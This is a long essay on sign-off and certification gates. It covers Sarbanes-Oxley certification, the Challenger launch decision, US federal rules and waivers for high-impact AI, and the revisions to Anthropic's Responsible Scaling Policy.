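Research on later accounts offers more direct evidence. Daniel Cohen, Aiyesha Dey and Thomas Lys reported in 2008 that companies manipulated their accounting estimates less after Sarbanes-Oxley, but made more changes to the business itself to hit profit targets, such as cutting research spending. An executive can truthfully certify the resulting profit. The act may therefore have made accounts more accurate without making companies better run. Its changes to auditing could explain some of the improvement in accuracy.

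*Do Ceo/Cfo Certifications Provide a Signal of Credible Financial Reporting?* (2014) finds that firms that voluntarily included certificates were less likely to inflate their earnings. Executives with honest accounts have less to fear from signing, so this does not show that certification made the firms honest.

India provides a better comparison, because a 2013 law made certification compulsory for annual accounts but not for quarterly ones. When managers at many companies nudge profits up to a round number, such as from 798 million to 800 million, the second digit is zero too often and nine too rarely. Before the law, the second digits of annual profits differed significantly from the expected pattern. Afterwards they did not, while quarterly profits showed no improvement. Auditors also examine annual accounts more thoroughly than quarterly ones, so the law's other reforms, which included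 compulsory rotation of auditors, may explain part of the difference.

### The acquittal of Richard Scrushy

Richard Scrushy was the first chief executive tried for falsely certifying accounts under Sarbanes-Oxley. He had founded HealthSouth, a chain of rehabilitation hospitals that overstated its profits by about $2.7 billion. Five former finance chiefs pleaded guilty and testified against him, while Scrushy said his subordinates had deceived him. In June 2005 a jury in Alabama acquitted him on all 36 counts.

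The signature did affect one of those finance chiefs. Weston Smith testified that he had wanted to resign in August 2002 rather than certify false accounts under the new law, and that Scrushy talked him into signing. Smith went to the authorities the following March. If his account is right, the requirement may have helped expose the fraud, though it did not prevent the false certification.

In 2009 a judge in a shareholders' lawsuit, which required less proof than a criminal conviction, found Scrushy responsible for the fraud and ordered him to pay about $2.9 billion. Prosecutors have seldom charged executives with false certification since the acquittal, and it is hard to tell why. Executives may be signing fewer false reports, but a prosecutor who can prove that a signer knew the accounts were false can usually charge the underlying fraud, so the certificate adds little to the case.

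A smaller penalty that does not depend on what the executive knew may be easier to enforce. Section 304 of the act lets the SEC recover bonuses from top executives whose companies have to correct their accounts because of misconduct, even if somebody else was to blame. In 2011 Maynard Jenkins, the former chief executive of the car-parts retailer CSK Auto, agreed to return $2.8 million, although the SEC had not accused him of taking part in the fraud. The risk of losing money gives executives a reason to look for problems, whereas section 906 punishes only those who knew of them.

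### Signing at the top of the form

Signing might also make people more honest without any threat of punishment, by reminding them that lying is wrong. In 2012 Lisa Shu and colleagues published what looked like good evidence for a version of this idea in *Signing at the Beginning Makes Ethics Salient and Decreases Dishonest Self-reports*. They proposed that people should sign a form before they fill it in, because by the end they have already decided whether to lie.

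In two laboratory experiments, with 101 and 60 participants, people solved puzzles and then reported their earnings and travel expenses on a mock tax form. They could claim more than they had earned, but the researchers secretly knew their real scores. Those who signed a declaration of honesty at the top of the form cheated less than those who signed at the bottom. In a third experiment, 13,488 customers of a car insurer reported their mileage. Customers who signed at the top reported driving about 26,100 miles, compared with 23,700 for the others. Because driving more can raise the premium, the researchers took the higher figure as a sign of honesty. Governments in several countries tried putting the signature at the top of their own forms.

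Five of the original researchers later helped to overturn the result. Kristal, Whillans and colleagues (2020), in *Signing at the beginning versus at the end does not decrease dishonesty*, ran six studies with 5,794 participants and found no benefit from signing first. One study repeated the first laboratory experiment with 1,235 people, about twelve times as many as before. They also noticed that the two groups in the insurance data had different odometer readings before the experiment began, averaging about 59,700 miles for customers who would sign at the top and about 75,000 for the others. With thousands of customers in each group, random assignment would almost never produce such a large gap.

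In August 2021 three behavioural scientists who check published research on the blog Data Colada showed that someone had fabricated the insurance data. Most drivers cover a typical distance and few drive very far, but the distances in this file were spread evenly between zero and 50,000 miles and then stopped abruptly. The journal retracted the paper on September 13, 2021, according to a note by Mazar (2023), a co-author of the paper.

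After the retraction, there is no good evidence that moving a signature to the top of a form makes people more honest. Kristal and colleagues explicitly make no claim about whether signing is better than not signing. Explicit promises have worked better in experiments. In 2024 Janis Zickfeld and colleagues tested 21 honesty oaths on more than 21,000 people who played a tax game for money. Ten of the oaths increased tax compliance by 4.5 to 8.5 percentage points, and the other 11 made no clear difference, so the wording seems to matter.

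The people in all these experiments knew the truth and could gain by lying about it. But a certifier at a sign-off gate often has to rely on evidence from other people who disagree about what it means.

### The evening before the Challenger launch

Before each space shuttle flight, contractors certified in writing that their parts were ready. Project managers at NASA centres, the shuttle programme manager and finally NASA headquarters then reviewed these certifications. Joe Kilminster, a vice president at Morton Thiokol, signed for Challenger's solid rocket boosters on January 9, 1986. The Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident (the Rogers Commission) later found that several inches of paperwork from these reviews did not mention the problems with the boosters' seals.

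Thiokol built each booster in segments and sealed the joints between them with pairs of rubber O-rings. Cold makes rubber stiffer and slower to fill a gap. On January 27, the day before the launch, forecasters expected about 26°F (−3°C) at liftoff. The coldest O-rings on any earlier flight had been at 53°F (12°C), and on that flight hot gas had blown past the first ring in a joint and left jet-black soot behind it.

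Thiokol's engineers told NASA in a teleconference that evening not to launch below 53°F. Managers at NASA's Marshall Space Flight Center, which oversaw the boosters, pointed to weaknesses in the data. Gas had also leaked past a ring on a flight at 75°F, and the engineer Roger Boisjoly could not quantify the danger when they asked him to. George Hardy, a deputy director at Marshall, said he was appalled by the recommendation but would not launch against the contractor's advice. Lawrence Mulloy, who managed the boosters for NASA, objected that Thiokol was inventing a new launch rule on the eve of a launch. Kilminster at first supported his engineers.

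Thiokol's objection would therefore have stopped the launch if the company had kept to it. But its managers asked for five minutes to talk privately and took about thirty. Boisjoly and a colleague, Arnold Thompson, argued against launching until they realised that nobody was listening. Jerry Mason, the most senior manager present, then told Robert Lund, the vice president for engineering, to take off his engineering hat and put on his management hat. Four managers, including Lund, decided to recommend the launch.

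Lund later told the Rogers Commission that the burden of proof had changed. Contractors were used to NASA demanding proof that their hardware was ready, but that evening "we had to prove to them that we weren't ready". The physicist Richard Feynman, a member of the Commission, explained why the engineers could not do that. Five of the seals held on the flight, so the engineers could not have proved that all of them would fail. They could show only that they had no evidence the seals would work in such cold, which would have been enough to stop the launch under the usual burden of proof.

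Hardy asked for the new recommendation in writing. Allan McDonald, Thiokol's senior representative at the launch site, thought he would have to sign it and refused. He told the Rogers Commission that the decision belonged to the engineers who understood the problem best. He denied press reports that his supervisor had overruled him, and said that in his experience contractors had settled such late questions orally. Mulloy testified that he knew of no request for McDonald to sign, since Kilminster signed all such documents. Kilminster signed this one and faxed it from Utah shortly before midnight.

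McDonald had also told the NASA managers that he would not want to explain the launch to a board of inquiry. The prospect of personal blame made him cautious, as it did the two FDA officials, and in both cases someone else signed.

The signed fax then reassured people who had missed the argument. At about 5 a.m. William Lucas, the director of Marshall, learned that some people at Thiokol had at first opposed launching below 53°F. Asked why he had not told the officials in charge of the launch, he said he had seen a document signed by Kilminster indicating that the temperature would not be a significant problem. The fax listed technical concerns about cold O-rings but did not mention that engineers still objected to the launch. Section 302 of Sarbanes-Oxley requires executives to report some bad news to auditors and directors outside the management chain, whereas Thiokol's fax went to the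 same NASA managers who had challenged its engineers. The Rogers Commission noted with surprise that nobody had invited a safety representative to the teleconference.

The launch director, Gene Thomas, testified that he would have stopped the launch if he had known about the 53°F recommendation. Challenger broke apart 73 seconds after liftoff, and all seven crew members died.

### The waived launch constraint

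NASA had formally recognised part of the O-ring problem six months earlier. After a flight in April 1985, engineers discovered that the first O-ring in a booster's nozzle joint had never sealed, and that hot gas had begun to erode the second. Mulloy responded in July with a launch constraint, which required managers to resolve the problem, or explain why it would not recur, before the next flight. He then waived it for six flights in a row and again for Challenger.

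Mulloy told the Rogers Commission that the constraint required his team to present the latest data at each review and check that the damage was still within what they had seen and tested. By his account, a waiver recorded a technical judgment. But the same person imposed the constraint and waived it, and the officials at the top two levels of the review did not know it existed, so they could not ask why a problem serious enough to stop a launch had not stopped any.

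The constraint covered the nozzle joints, but the leak that destroyed Challenger was in a joint between two booster segments. Sally Ride, an astronaut on the Commission, asked Mulloy why he had not put a constraint on the segment joints too. He replied that, until the nozzle failure, the first O-ring had always sealed despite some erosion. Ride suggested that the failure cast doubt on his team's analysis of the other joints. Mulloy answered that a leak test at too low a pressure had hidden the faulty nozzle ring, and that the other joints already had a stronger test. Enforcing the constraint might therefore not have fixed the joint that failed, but it would have grounded the shuttle while engineers investigated.

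### Vaughan's explanation

The sociologist Diane Vaughan told Columbia Magazine in *How the Challenger Disaster Became a Case Study* that she began studying the accident because it looked like a typical case of misconduct. But after working through NASA's records and rules, she argued in *Rational Choice, Situated Action, and the Social Control of Organizations* (1998) that the managers broke no rules, meant no harm, and made a mistake that years of earlier decisions had led to.

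Before every flight, NASA required the engineers and managers responsible for each part to judge it an "Acceptable Risk". When the O-rings first showed unexpected damage, the booster team treated it as a heightened risk. They analysed it, identified a local cause, made a repair and concluded that the seals could tolerate that much damage. The next flights often went well. When worse damage appeared, the team compared it with what they had already accepted and extended the limit, so over the years the same "Acceptable Risk" label came to cover more damage. Vaughan calls this the normalisation of deviance, in which people come to treat repeated departures from what they once expected as normal.

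NASA's reviewers questioned the booster team aggressively but depended on it for information, because the shuttle had 60 million parts and nobody at headquarters could analyse each one afresh. The evidence was also hard to interpret, as one attempt to make the seals safer shows. Technicians tested the nozzle joints by forcing gas into them, and raised the pressure to be sure that the O-rings sealed. The higher pressure also blew holes in the protective putty, through which hot gas could reach the rings. According to the Rogers Commission, the share of flights with damage or leaks at these joints rose from 12% to 56% after the first pressure increase, and to 88% after the second. Mulloy's team knew that the test made holes, but valued the assurance that the first ring could seal.

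Vaughan and the Rogers Commission disagree about whether NASA broke its own rules. The Commission cites a NASA requirement to report launch constraints to the shuttle programme's manager, but this was not done. Vaughan maintains that the actions the Commission called violations followed NASA's procedures. Even if Mulloy broke a rule, that would not explain why Thiokol's engineers had supported flight after flight with damaged seals. Her account fits Boisjoly less well, because he had not come to see the damage as normal. In July 1985 he warned Lund in a memo that a failed joint could cost lives. But Vaughan reports that all but one of Thiokol's engineers left the teleconference expecting more damage to the boosters rather than a catastrophe.

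If Vaughan is right, harsher penalties for signers would have done little to stop the launch. The threat of punishment deters people who know they are taking a serious risk, but most of those involved thought the risk was small. In the signing model, a large loss has little effect on a certifier who believes the chance of failure is close to zero. Vaughan accepts that people should answer for the harm they cause, but argues that replacing them is not enough, because their successors will face the same schedules and habits. She suggests frequent visits by outside regulators, who may notice what insiders take for granted, and production goals that match the available resources.

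Vaughan also criticises the standard of evidence that NASA applied that evening. Demanding rigorous numbers makes sense when someone argues that a launch is safe, but she thinks the observations and intuition of the experts closest to the hardware should be enough to stop a launch in untested conditions. Numbers supporting the engineers did exist. After the accident, two investigators who were not engineers compared temperature and booster damage across all the earlier launches and found a clear link between cold and damage. Thiokol's engineers had prepared their charts in a few hours, and nobody had thought to chart that comparison.

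## Waivers for high-impact AI in US federal agencies

Each US federal agency decides which of its AI systems are risky enough to need safeguards, and its Chief AI Officer may waive those safeguards. This is similar to what happened at NASA before the Challenger launch, when the same manager imposed a launch constraint and waived it.

The Office of Management and Budget (OMB), the White House office that supervises the agencies, sets the rules. In April 2025 it issued the memorandum *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust* (M-25-21), which replaced the Biden administration's 2024 memorandum, *Advancing Governance, Innovation, and Risk Management for Agency Use of Artificial Intelligence* (M-24-10). Neither memorandum covers national security systems, and intelligence agencies do not have to apply the safeguards. M-25-21 kept most of the earlier safeguards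 but made it easier to decide that a system does not need them.

### What counts as high-impact AI

An AI use is high-impact if its output serves as "a principal basis" for a decision or action with a legal, material, binding or significant effect on rights or safety. OMB presumes that 15 kinds of use are high-impact, including diagnosing patients, identifying criminal suspects and screening applicants for federal jobs.

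Informed people can disagree about what counts as a principal basis. If a caseworker reads an AI summary before refusing someone a benefit, the refusal may rest on the summary, the original file or both. OMB states that a use can be high-impact whether or not a human oversees the decision, but it doesn't state how much influence the AI must have. In FedScoop's *Disclosed government AI use increased by 70% in 2025, per OMB*, Sorelle Friedler, a computer scientist who worked on the policy in the Biden White House, suggested asking instead whether the AI is part of the decision-making process. That would be easier to answer, but it would also classify many trivial uses as high-impact.

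The 2024 memo already contained the phrase "a principal basis", so the phrase cannot explain what changed in 2025. Agencies' 2025 plans for complying with the new memo did not settle what the phrase means. According to FedScoop's *Here's how federal agencies say they're tackling AI use under Trump*, agencies varied widely in how they approached high-impact uses.

### The safeguards and the signature

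Before an agency uses high-impact AI, it must test the system and write an impact assessment covering its purpose, data, costs and possible effects on privacy and civil rights. Someone in the agency who did not help develop the system reviews the assessment, and an official signs to accept the risk. Once the system is running, the agency must monitor it, train its operators and provide human oversight. People affected by the system's decisions should be able to appeal to a human "when appropriate". An agency that does not comply must stop using the system, so the agency formally bears the burden of proof.

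The reviewer can record concerns but cannot veto the system. OMB wants officials at the "lowest appropriate level" to accept risks, and encourages agencies to choose officials who are accountable for what the system is meant to achieve. These officials know the work well, but they also have a stake in launching the system.

The criterion has also become looser. Under M-24-10, agencies were not supposed to use AI unless its benefits "meaningfully" outweighed its risks. Under M-25-21, they are to describe the benefits and impacts, and to stop if they cannot properly mitigate the risks, but they no longer have to weigh the benefits against the risks. An official can therefore sign without concluding that the system is worth its risks. The memo also creates no rights for the public, so a person wrongly refused a government benefit would have to sue under some other law.

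### Three ways to avoid the safeguards

M-25-21 offers agencies three exemptions for a use that would otherwise need the safeguards.

| | Finding that a use is not high-impact | Waiver | Pilot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who decides | An "appropriate agency official", who notifies the Chief AI Officer | The Chief AI Officer, who cannot delegate the decision | The Chief AI Officer |
| Grounds | The use does not meet the definition | A risk assessment shows that a safeguard would increase overall risk or be "an unacceptable impediment to critical agency operations" | The programme is limited in scale and duration |
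| What the agency may skip | All the safeguards | The safeguards named in the waiver | Any safeguard that is not practicable |
| Report to OMB | On request | Within 30 days | No separate report |
| Later check | The Chief AI Officer may revisit it | The Chief AI Officer must recertify it every year | No fixed date |

Under M-24-10, deciding that a use presumed to need safeguards did not need them took about as much work as obtaining a waiver. Only the Chief AI Officer could make that decision, based on a documented risk assessment, and the officer had to send OMB the evidence within 30 days. The waiver clause has hardly changed since then, but reclassifying a system this way now takes less work than obtaining a waiver, even though it can remove more safeguards.

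The waiver is also stricter than the Pentagon's waiver for urgent military need, because agencies must renew it and publish a summary. M-25-21 requires agencies to publish each finding that a use presumed to be high-impact is not, with the reason. OMB's *2024 Guidance for AI Use Case Inventories* (2024) covered both waivers and these findings, but its *Guidance on 2025 Agency Artificial Intelligence Reporting* (2025) gives detailed instructions only for waivers.

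The pilot exemption is new. M-24-10 exempted controlled testing and the evaluation of products before purchase, but had no general exemption for pilots. The new memo sets no maximum number of users or months for a pilot.

### One system from classification to decision

The Office of Refugee Resettlement, part of the Department of Health and Human Services (HHS), looks after migrant children who are without their parents. When border officers separate a child from a parent, they must send the office certain details about the parent. These arrive as free text, and required information is sometimes missing. The office uses an AI tool, developed with the software company Palantir, to extract the details and identify gaps. FedScoop's *Fewer than 1% of HHS’s AI uses are ‘high impact’* compares how HHS classified the tool in two successive years.

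In 2024 HHS labelled the tool "safety-impacting", which meant it needed the safeguards. In the 2025 inventory, HHS accepted that the tool fell in a category OMB presumes to be high-impact, so an official had to explain in writing why it did not meet the definition. The published reason was that the tool was "narrowly focused on extracting key data points from scanned notices" and that its output was not a principal basis for any relevant decision. The Chief AI Officer could have overruled this but evidently did not, so under M-25-21 HHS no longer has to test the tool, assess its impact or have anyone accept the risk.

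The explanation is plausible. The tool does not decide where a child will live, and staff used to track the same information inconsistently by hand. But if the tool wrongly marks a record as complete, staff may never ask for a missing detail about a parent. HHS could measure how often this happens by running the tool on past notices, but the explanation quoted by FedScoop includes no error rate.

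If HHS had classified the tool as high-impact, the tool would have needed a test, an independent reviewer and a signature. To skip only the test, the Chief AI Officer would have had to show that testing would increase the overall risk or seriously impede critical operations. A test on old records seems very unlikely to do either.

HHS listed only two high-impact uses among nearly 450, and neither was in operation. At the Department of Veterans Affairs (VA), 59% of uses were high-impact. The VA runs a large hospital system while HHS mainly funds and regulates care, which would explain some of the difference. But HHS also planned a tool that would give nursing scholarship essays their first score, and did not mark it even as presumed high-impact.

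### What happened at the deadlines

Under M-24-10, agencies had until December 1, 2024 to apply the safeguards, stop using the AI or get an extension. The federal Chief Information Officers Council's *Executive Order 13960 AI Use Case Inventories Reference* (2024) shows that OMB granted extensions of up to a year for 206 of the 227 uses (91%) then labelled as affecting rights or safety. Many of the extended uses already met some of the requirements, since Martorana (2025) reported in *AI in Action* that agencies had completed impact assessments for more than 80% of uses with those labels. Before the year was up, M-25-21 replaced M-24-10 and set a new deadline of April 3, 2026.

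The 2025 inventory lists 3,611 AI uses, according to AI Analytics' *The Federal AI Use Case Inventory*, which tabulated OMB's data. Agencies classified 445 of them, or 12%, as high-impact, and determined that another 110 were presumed high-impact but did not qualify. In 2024, about 16% had equivalent labels. The share fell partly because NASA added hundreds of research projects to its list. Without NASA, the 2025 share is about 14%.

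AI Analytics also found that agencies left the entries on each safeguard blank for about 71% of high-impact uses. The blanks may overstate noncompliance, because OMB required those answers only for fully deployed systems. The VA, for example, listed 215 high-impact uses, but only 90 were fully deployed in April. Of the 127 uses across government with an answer about testing, agencies had finished testing 45 and were still working on the other 82.

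After the April deadline, FedScoop's *AI risk management deadline hits federal agencies. Not all were ready* compared the responses of 28 agencies:

- The VA reported on the safeguards for its 90 deployed systems. It retired four others or moved them back to an earlier stage.
- The Department of Energy reclassified its two deployed high-impact uses, both versions of Microsoft's Copilot assistant, as not high-impact.
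- The Environmental Protection Agency reclassified a records system, while its one deployed high-impact use still lacked some safeguards.
- The Department of Labor said it had paused or discontinued every use that fell short.
- NASA said its only high-impact use had the proper safeguards, but its own inventory showed that the independent review was unfinished.
- The Departments of Justice and Homeland Security had posted no updates. Together they had 169 high-impact uses, 38% of the government's total.

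Most agencies did not mention waivers, and FedScoop described only one in use. The Department of Energy had waived the independent review of a document search tool at Los Alamos National Laboratory, though the review was not compulsory because the department had classified the tool as not high-impact.

FedScoop's *Homeland Security's updated AI inventory raises more questions than it answers* (2026) describes changes the Department of Homeland Security (DHS) made to its inventory in July. Since September 2025, Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE) had been using a tool that tracks licence plates, with its safeguards still "in progress". ICE moved the tool back to pilot status without explanation and deleted the safeguard entries. Customs and Border Protection decided that an identity app for travellers was no longer high-impact, gave no reason and erased the entries it had already completed.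 DHS also reclassified an airport screening tool as high-impact, so not all of its revisions reduced scrutiny.

ICE also retired Hurricane Score, which it had used since 2019 to rate how likely immigrants were to abscond. It may have done so because of the safeguards or because the tool did not work well. OMB's inventory form has no field for the reason a system was retired, so the 314 retired uses in the 2025 inventory are weak evidence of restraint. The form also has no field for who signed for the risk or whether an official ever refused to.

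Agencies write the entries themselves. Lawfare reports that the DHS Inspector General found the department had not done enough to show that its AI systems comply with the required practices.

### Is the waiver or the classification the larger escape?

On the public record, agencies avoid the requirements far more often through classification than through waivers. They exempted 110 presumed high-impact uses in the 2025 inventory, while FedScoop could describe only one waiver. Not all of the 110 exemptions are evasions, because OMB made its list of presumed uses broad and expected agencies to remove some of them, and a general office assistant such as Copilot often fits the definition poorly. The figure leaves out systems that agencies never marked as presumed high-impact, such as the scholarship tool.

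Agencies could also miss the deadline. FedScoop reported that in January 2026 ICE was using Mobile Fortify, an app that identifies people from photographs, while the app's impact assessment was unfinished. DHS did not publish its updated safeguard entries until July, and it has not explained what happened after the April deadline to systems with unfinished safeguards. An agency that can be three months late without visible consequences has little reason to write a waiver.

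In August 2026 the Office of Personnel Management (OPM), which oversees federal hiring, made it easier for agencies to avoid the requirements for high-impact AI by classifying a system as not high-impact. *OPM memo attempts to clear path for more AI use* (Alder, 2026) reported OPM's advice that AI used to evaluate job applicants is generally not high-impact. OPM reasons that if an official independently reviews the data and the AI's logic before adopting its work, the official supplies a separate justification for the decision. Quinn Anex-Ries of the Center for Democracy & Technology objected that an AI's summaries and recommendations can still strongly affect who gets hired.

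OPM's reasoning depends on officials having time to do the review. Will (2026) reported in *Keeping a human in the AI loop is ‘untenable’ due to cuts* that in October an Agriculture Department IT official called keeping a human in the loop "untenable" because of cuts. An official with hundreds of applications and no time to read them may approve the AI's ranking unchanged, which would make the ranking the principal basis for the decision in practice.

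OPM issued its advice because it thought agencies were "overly cautious" and treated any use of AI in hiring as high-impact. If OPM was right, the vague criterion had been restraining agencies, much as misunderstandings of the Pentagon's directive may have held back autonomous weapons. The advice removed some of that restraint without changing the definition.

Waivers matter more where an agency bans a use outright, because classifying the system as low-risk does not lift the ban. A DHS directive that took effect in September 2026 prohibits improper large-scale surveillance with AI, but lets the department's Chief AI Officer waive any of its requirements, including the prohibitions (Wilkinson, 2026, *What's new in Homeland Security's updated AI policy*). A waiver must be consistent with the law and government-wide policy, including M-25-21. Tom Bowman of the Center for Democracy & Technology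 objects that waivers need no independent review by the privacy or civil rights offices and have no expiry date. The directive also does not require the department to notify Congress or the public, so outsiders may not learn when the department lifts a ban.

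## Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy

A company that writes its own sign-off rules can change them, so it rarely needs a waiver. Anthropic, which develops the Claude AI models, has revised its rules eight times. In September 2023 it became the first AI company to publish a safety framework, a policy on when dangerous capabilities require safeguards and who decides. Anthropic promised in it not to train or deploy a dangerous model until adequate safeguards were in place. Under version 3.4, in force since July 2026, the chief executive and one other member of staff decide whether a model's benefits justify its risks.

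Anthropic's rule became easier to meet, but over the same three years the company held back in some respects. It built safeguards that lost it some legitimate business, and it kept some of its strongest models from the general public.

### From set safeguards to Risk Reports

The early versions consisted of if-then rules. If a model reached a capability threshold, such as being able to help people with basic technical training make biological weapons, Anthropic had to hold the model back until it had a matching set of safeguards, called an AI Safety Level. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025), the last version of this kind, describes a commitment to keep risks "below acceptable levels". The safety levels made the vague word "acceptable" more concrete, much as the FDA's rules on trials did for "substantial evidence".

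Anthropic began loosening the policy's details after a year. In October 2024 it reported several small breaches of the policy. It had finished one round of tests three days late and run others without basic techniques for drawing out a model's abilities. In one domain, it had not designed the tests to establish the required safety margin. The company judged that these lapses had created minimal risk. Version 2.0 of the policy then doubled the maximum interval between tests to six months and removed the fixed margin. Reaching the threshold for autonomous abilities would now prompt more testing instead of triggering stronger safeguards. Anthropic argued that frequent deadlines had produced worse tests, and that it had set the autonomy threshold before it understood the threat well.

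Version 3.0 replaced the policy's whole structure in February 2026. Anthropic now publishes recommendations for the industry, which it does not promise to follow alone, and a list of safety goals, which it calls "not hard commitments". Every three to six months it publishes a Risk Report, which explains how dangerous its models are, what safeguards they have and why the company believes the benefits justify the risks. The changelog in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), version 3.4, records each revision.

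| Version | In force from | Main changes |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | September 19, 2023 | First policy |
| 2.0 | October 15, 2024 | Replaces preset tests with an argument that a model is far enough from each threshold |
| 2.1 | March 31, 2025 | Splits the AI research threshold in two and drops a promise to define the next level's tests in advance |
| 2.2 | May 14, 2025 | Removes sophisticated insiders from the threats that security must withstand |
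| 3.0 | February 24, 2026 | Introduces Risk Reports, public goals and industry recommendations |
| 3.1 | April 2, 2026 | Redefines a doubling of AI progress and states that Anthropic may still pause voluntarily |
| 3.2 | April 29, 2026 | Lets the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an oversight body, request outside reviews and approve reviewers |
| 3.3 | May 26, 2026 | Rewrites the threshold for novel weapons |
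| 3.4 | July 8, 2026 | Rewrites the AI research threshold and lets fewer employees see the full Risk Report |

### Why Anthropic gave up the commitment

Anthropic's main reason is a collective action problem. If one careful developer pauses while others continue, the least careful companies set the pace, and the developer that paused loses its ability to do safety research and influence policy. The world might then be less safe than if nobody had paused. Anthropic accepts that this situation "has not yet arisen" but thinks it likely enough to prepare for.

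The argument relies on marginal risk, the risk that a model adds to what other developers' models already cause. If five companies each offer a model that could help an attacker equally well, and the attacker needs only one, withdrawing any single model changes nothing. Each company can therefore truthfully claim that its marginal risk is zero, although the five together create the whole danger. Anthropic recognises this problem and would prefer third parties to decide which developers must argue that their systems are safe, and whether those arguments are adequate. Until that happens, a company that reasons from marginal risk gives its rivals a reason to do the same.

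The second reason is that measurement is difficult. Anthropic says it cannot specify in advance which tests will show that a model has crossed a threshold, or which safeguards will then be enough. Version 3 therefore calls for a "strong argument" that risk is contained, whereas earlier versions listed controls. The company concedes that developers may differ greatly on what makes a good risk assessment, so this criterion is vague in the sense used for the other gates.

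The policy advocate Nathan Calvin included the loss of the unilateral commitment in a list of nine criticisms of Anthropic. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that Dario Amodei, the company's chief executive, replied that the new policy was necessary for flexibility and pointed to other decisions that had cost Anthropic money, including strict biology filters and a delay to one of its Mythos models. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the research organisation GovAI, argues that honesty about constraints is better than promises a company won't keep, but warns that other developers may use the change as an excuse to weaken their own commitments.

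In the first version of its policy, in 2023, Anthropic promised to stop if its models developed too quickly for it to put adequate safety measures in place. The promise was never as firm as it sounded, because Anthropic could always revise the policy and had warned that it might drop key commitments if competitors made no similar ones. The company still considers the situation possible. According to Associated Press' *Risks Spelled Out for Anthropic Investors Include Possible Harms From Runaway AI* (2026), it told prospective shareholders that this might happen.

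### How Anthropic reaches a decision

A Risk Report goes through four steps:

1. Anthropic's specialists assess the risks and draft the report.
2. Other staff criticise the draft, looking for weak methods, gaps and missing evidence. The company usually asks trusted outsiders for comments too.
3. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, the employee in charge of the policy, read the report together with the criticism. They decide whether the assessment is adequate and what to do about development and deployment.
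4. They send their decision, the report and the internal criticism to the board of directors and the Long-Term Benefit Trust.

The Trust is an independent body meant to hold Anthropic to its mission. According to an Anthropic announcement, the Trust itself appointed its newest member, Ben Bernanke, a former head of the US Federal Reserve. Ordinarily, the board and the Trust receive a decision already made by two insiders, who both work for the company that stands to gain from a launch.

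The procedure makes it harder to hide disagreement. Anthropic's directors should receive the staff's criticism with the report, whereas Thiokol's fax before the Challenger launch left out the engineers' objections. At least 200 employees also see the report's full text. Staff can report breaches of the policy anonymously, and a complaint about the scaling officer must be able to reach a board member.

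The rules are stricter when Anthropic relies on marginal risk. If it finds that AI systems like its own pose a high risk across the industry, and partly justifies going ahead by comparing itself with competitors, it must explain how its models and safeguards compare with theirs. It must also describe the benefits of continuing and what it has done to warn the public and encourage regulation. If the comparison plays "a major role" in the decision, both the board and the Trust must approve the report. However, the scaling officer makes judgment calls about how to interpret the policy, so one of the two people whose authority this rule limits may also decide when it applies. Anthropic has probably not needed to rely on marginal risk so far, because in August 2026 it rated the most serious risks as low in absolute terms.

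Anthropic does not publish a Risk Report before every launch. Between reports, the scaling officer approves relevant decisions, and Anthropic publishes a separate analysis when it releases a model significantly more capable than those it has already analysed. For a model that only its own staff use, the analysis is due within 30 days after Anthropic finds that the model could pose significantly greater risks, and staff may have been using the model for some time by then.

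The policy still promises delays, but only under conditions that depend on competitors. If Anthropic has a "highly capable" model and clear evidence that no rival will soon have one, it will wait until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it loses its lead. If every rival with such a model has strong safety measures, Anthropic will match them before proceeding. "Highly capable" means that a model has crossed the threshold for automating AI research, so any revision that makes this threshold harder to reach also postpones the point at which these promises apply.

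### Outside review and the yearly audit

The same threshold determines when Anthropic must accept outside review. Review is required if a Risk Report covers a highly capable model and the public version omits so much that readers could not judge its conclusions. The Trust can also request a review at any time. It had not done so by the August 2026 report, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*.

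Even when a review is required, it can arrive after the decision. Anthropic must send the report to reviewers within a week of submitting it to the board and the Trust, and then asks for public comments within 30 days. It hopes to complete reviews before the board and Trust consider a report, but does not yet require this. Reviewers cannot have a financial interest in Anthropic, and the Trust must approve their selection. They can publish their disagreements but cannot block a model.

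Anthropic has also sought reviews that the policy did not require, mostly from METR, a non-profit organisation that evaluates AI models. In its *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report*, METR concluded that the first Risk Report, from February 2026, did not adequately support its claim that the danger of a Claude model automating research was very low. The FDA would have sent a drug company a complete response letter if its evidence had fallen short, but Anthropic's policy attaches no such consequence to an unfavourable review.

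The reviews of the August report took longer than the month the policy expects. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) published *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* on October 20, more than two months after the report and seven weeks after Anthropic had released another model. They relied only on the company's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted their review but did neither.

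Anthropic used its redaction powers more freely on a deeper study of how far AI was speeding up the company's research. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying the evidence could help other AI developers. METR could still publish its main conclusions and describe what was missing. Outsiders therefore know what METR concluded but can check little of its reasoning.

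About once a year, Anthropic also commissions an outside audit of whether it followed the policy's main procedures. The audit focuses on "procedural compliance, not substantive outcomes", so an auditor could confirm that staff criticised a draft, that the right people approved it and that the board received it, without checking whether the risk was low. Michael Power described something close to this in *The Audit Society*. The audit could still find lapses like the late tests of 2024, and staff may criticise a draft more carefully if they know an auditor will look for their comments.

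### Claude Opus 4 and the security standard

Anthropic first applied its stricter safeguards, AI Safety Level 3, when it launched Claude Opus 4 on May 22, 2025. It could no longer rule out that the model could significantly help people make chemical, biological or nuclear weapons, though it had not established this. It therefore added filters that block dangerous requests and answers, and strengthened its protection against theft of the model. This is among the best evidence that the early policy restrained a release, because the company treated uncertainty as a reason for stricter safeguards and changed the product as well as its documentation.

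Eight days before the launch, Anthropic narrowed the security standard that came with those safeguards. The previous text excluded only highly sophisticated insiders working for a foreign state from the threats the company had to withstand. Version 2.2 amended a footnote to exclude all sophisticated insiders and all insiders compromised by a state.

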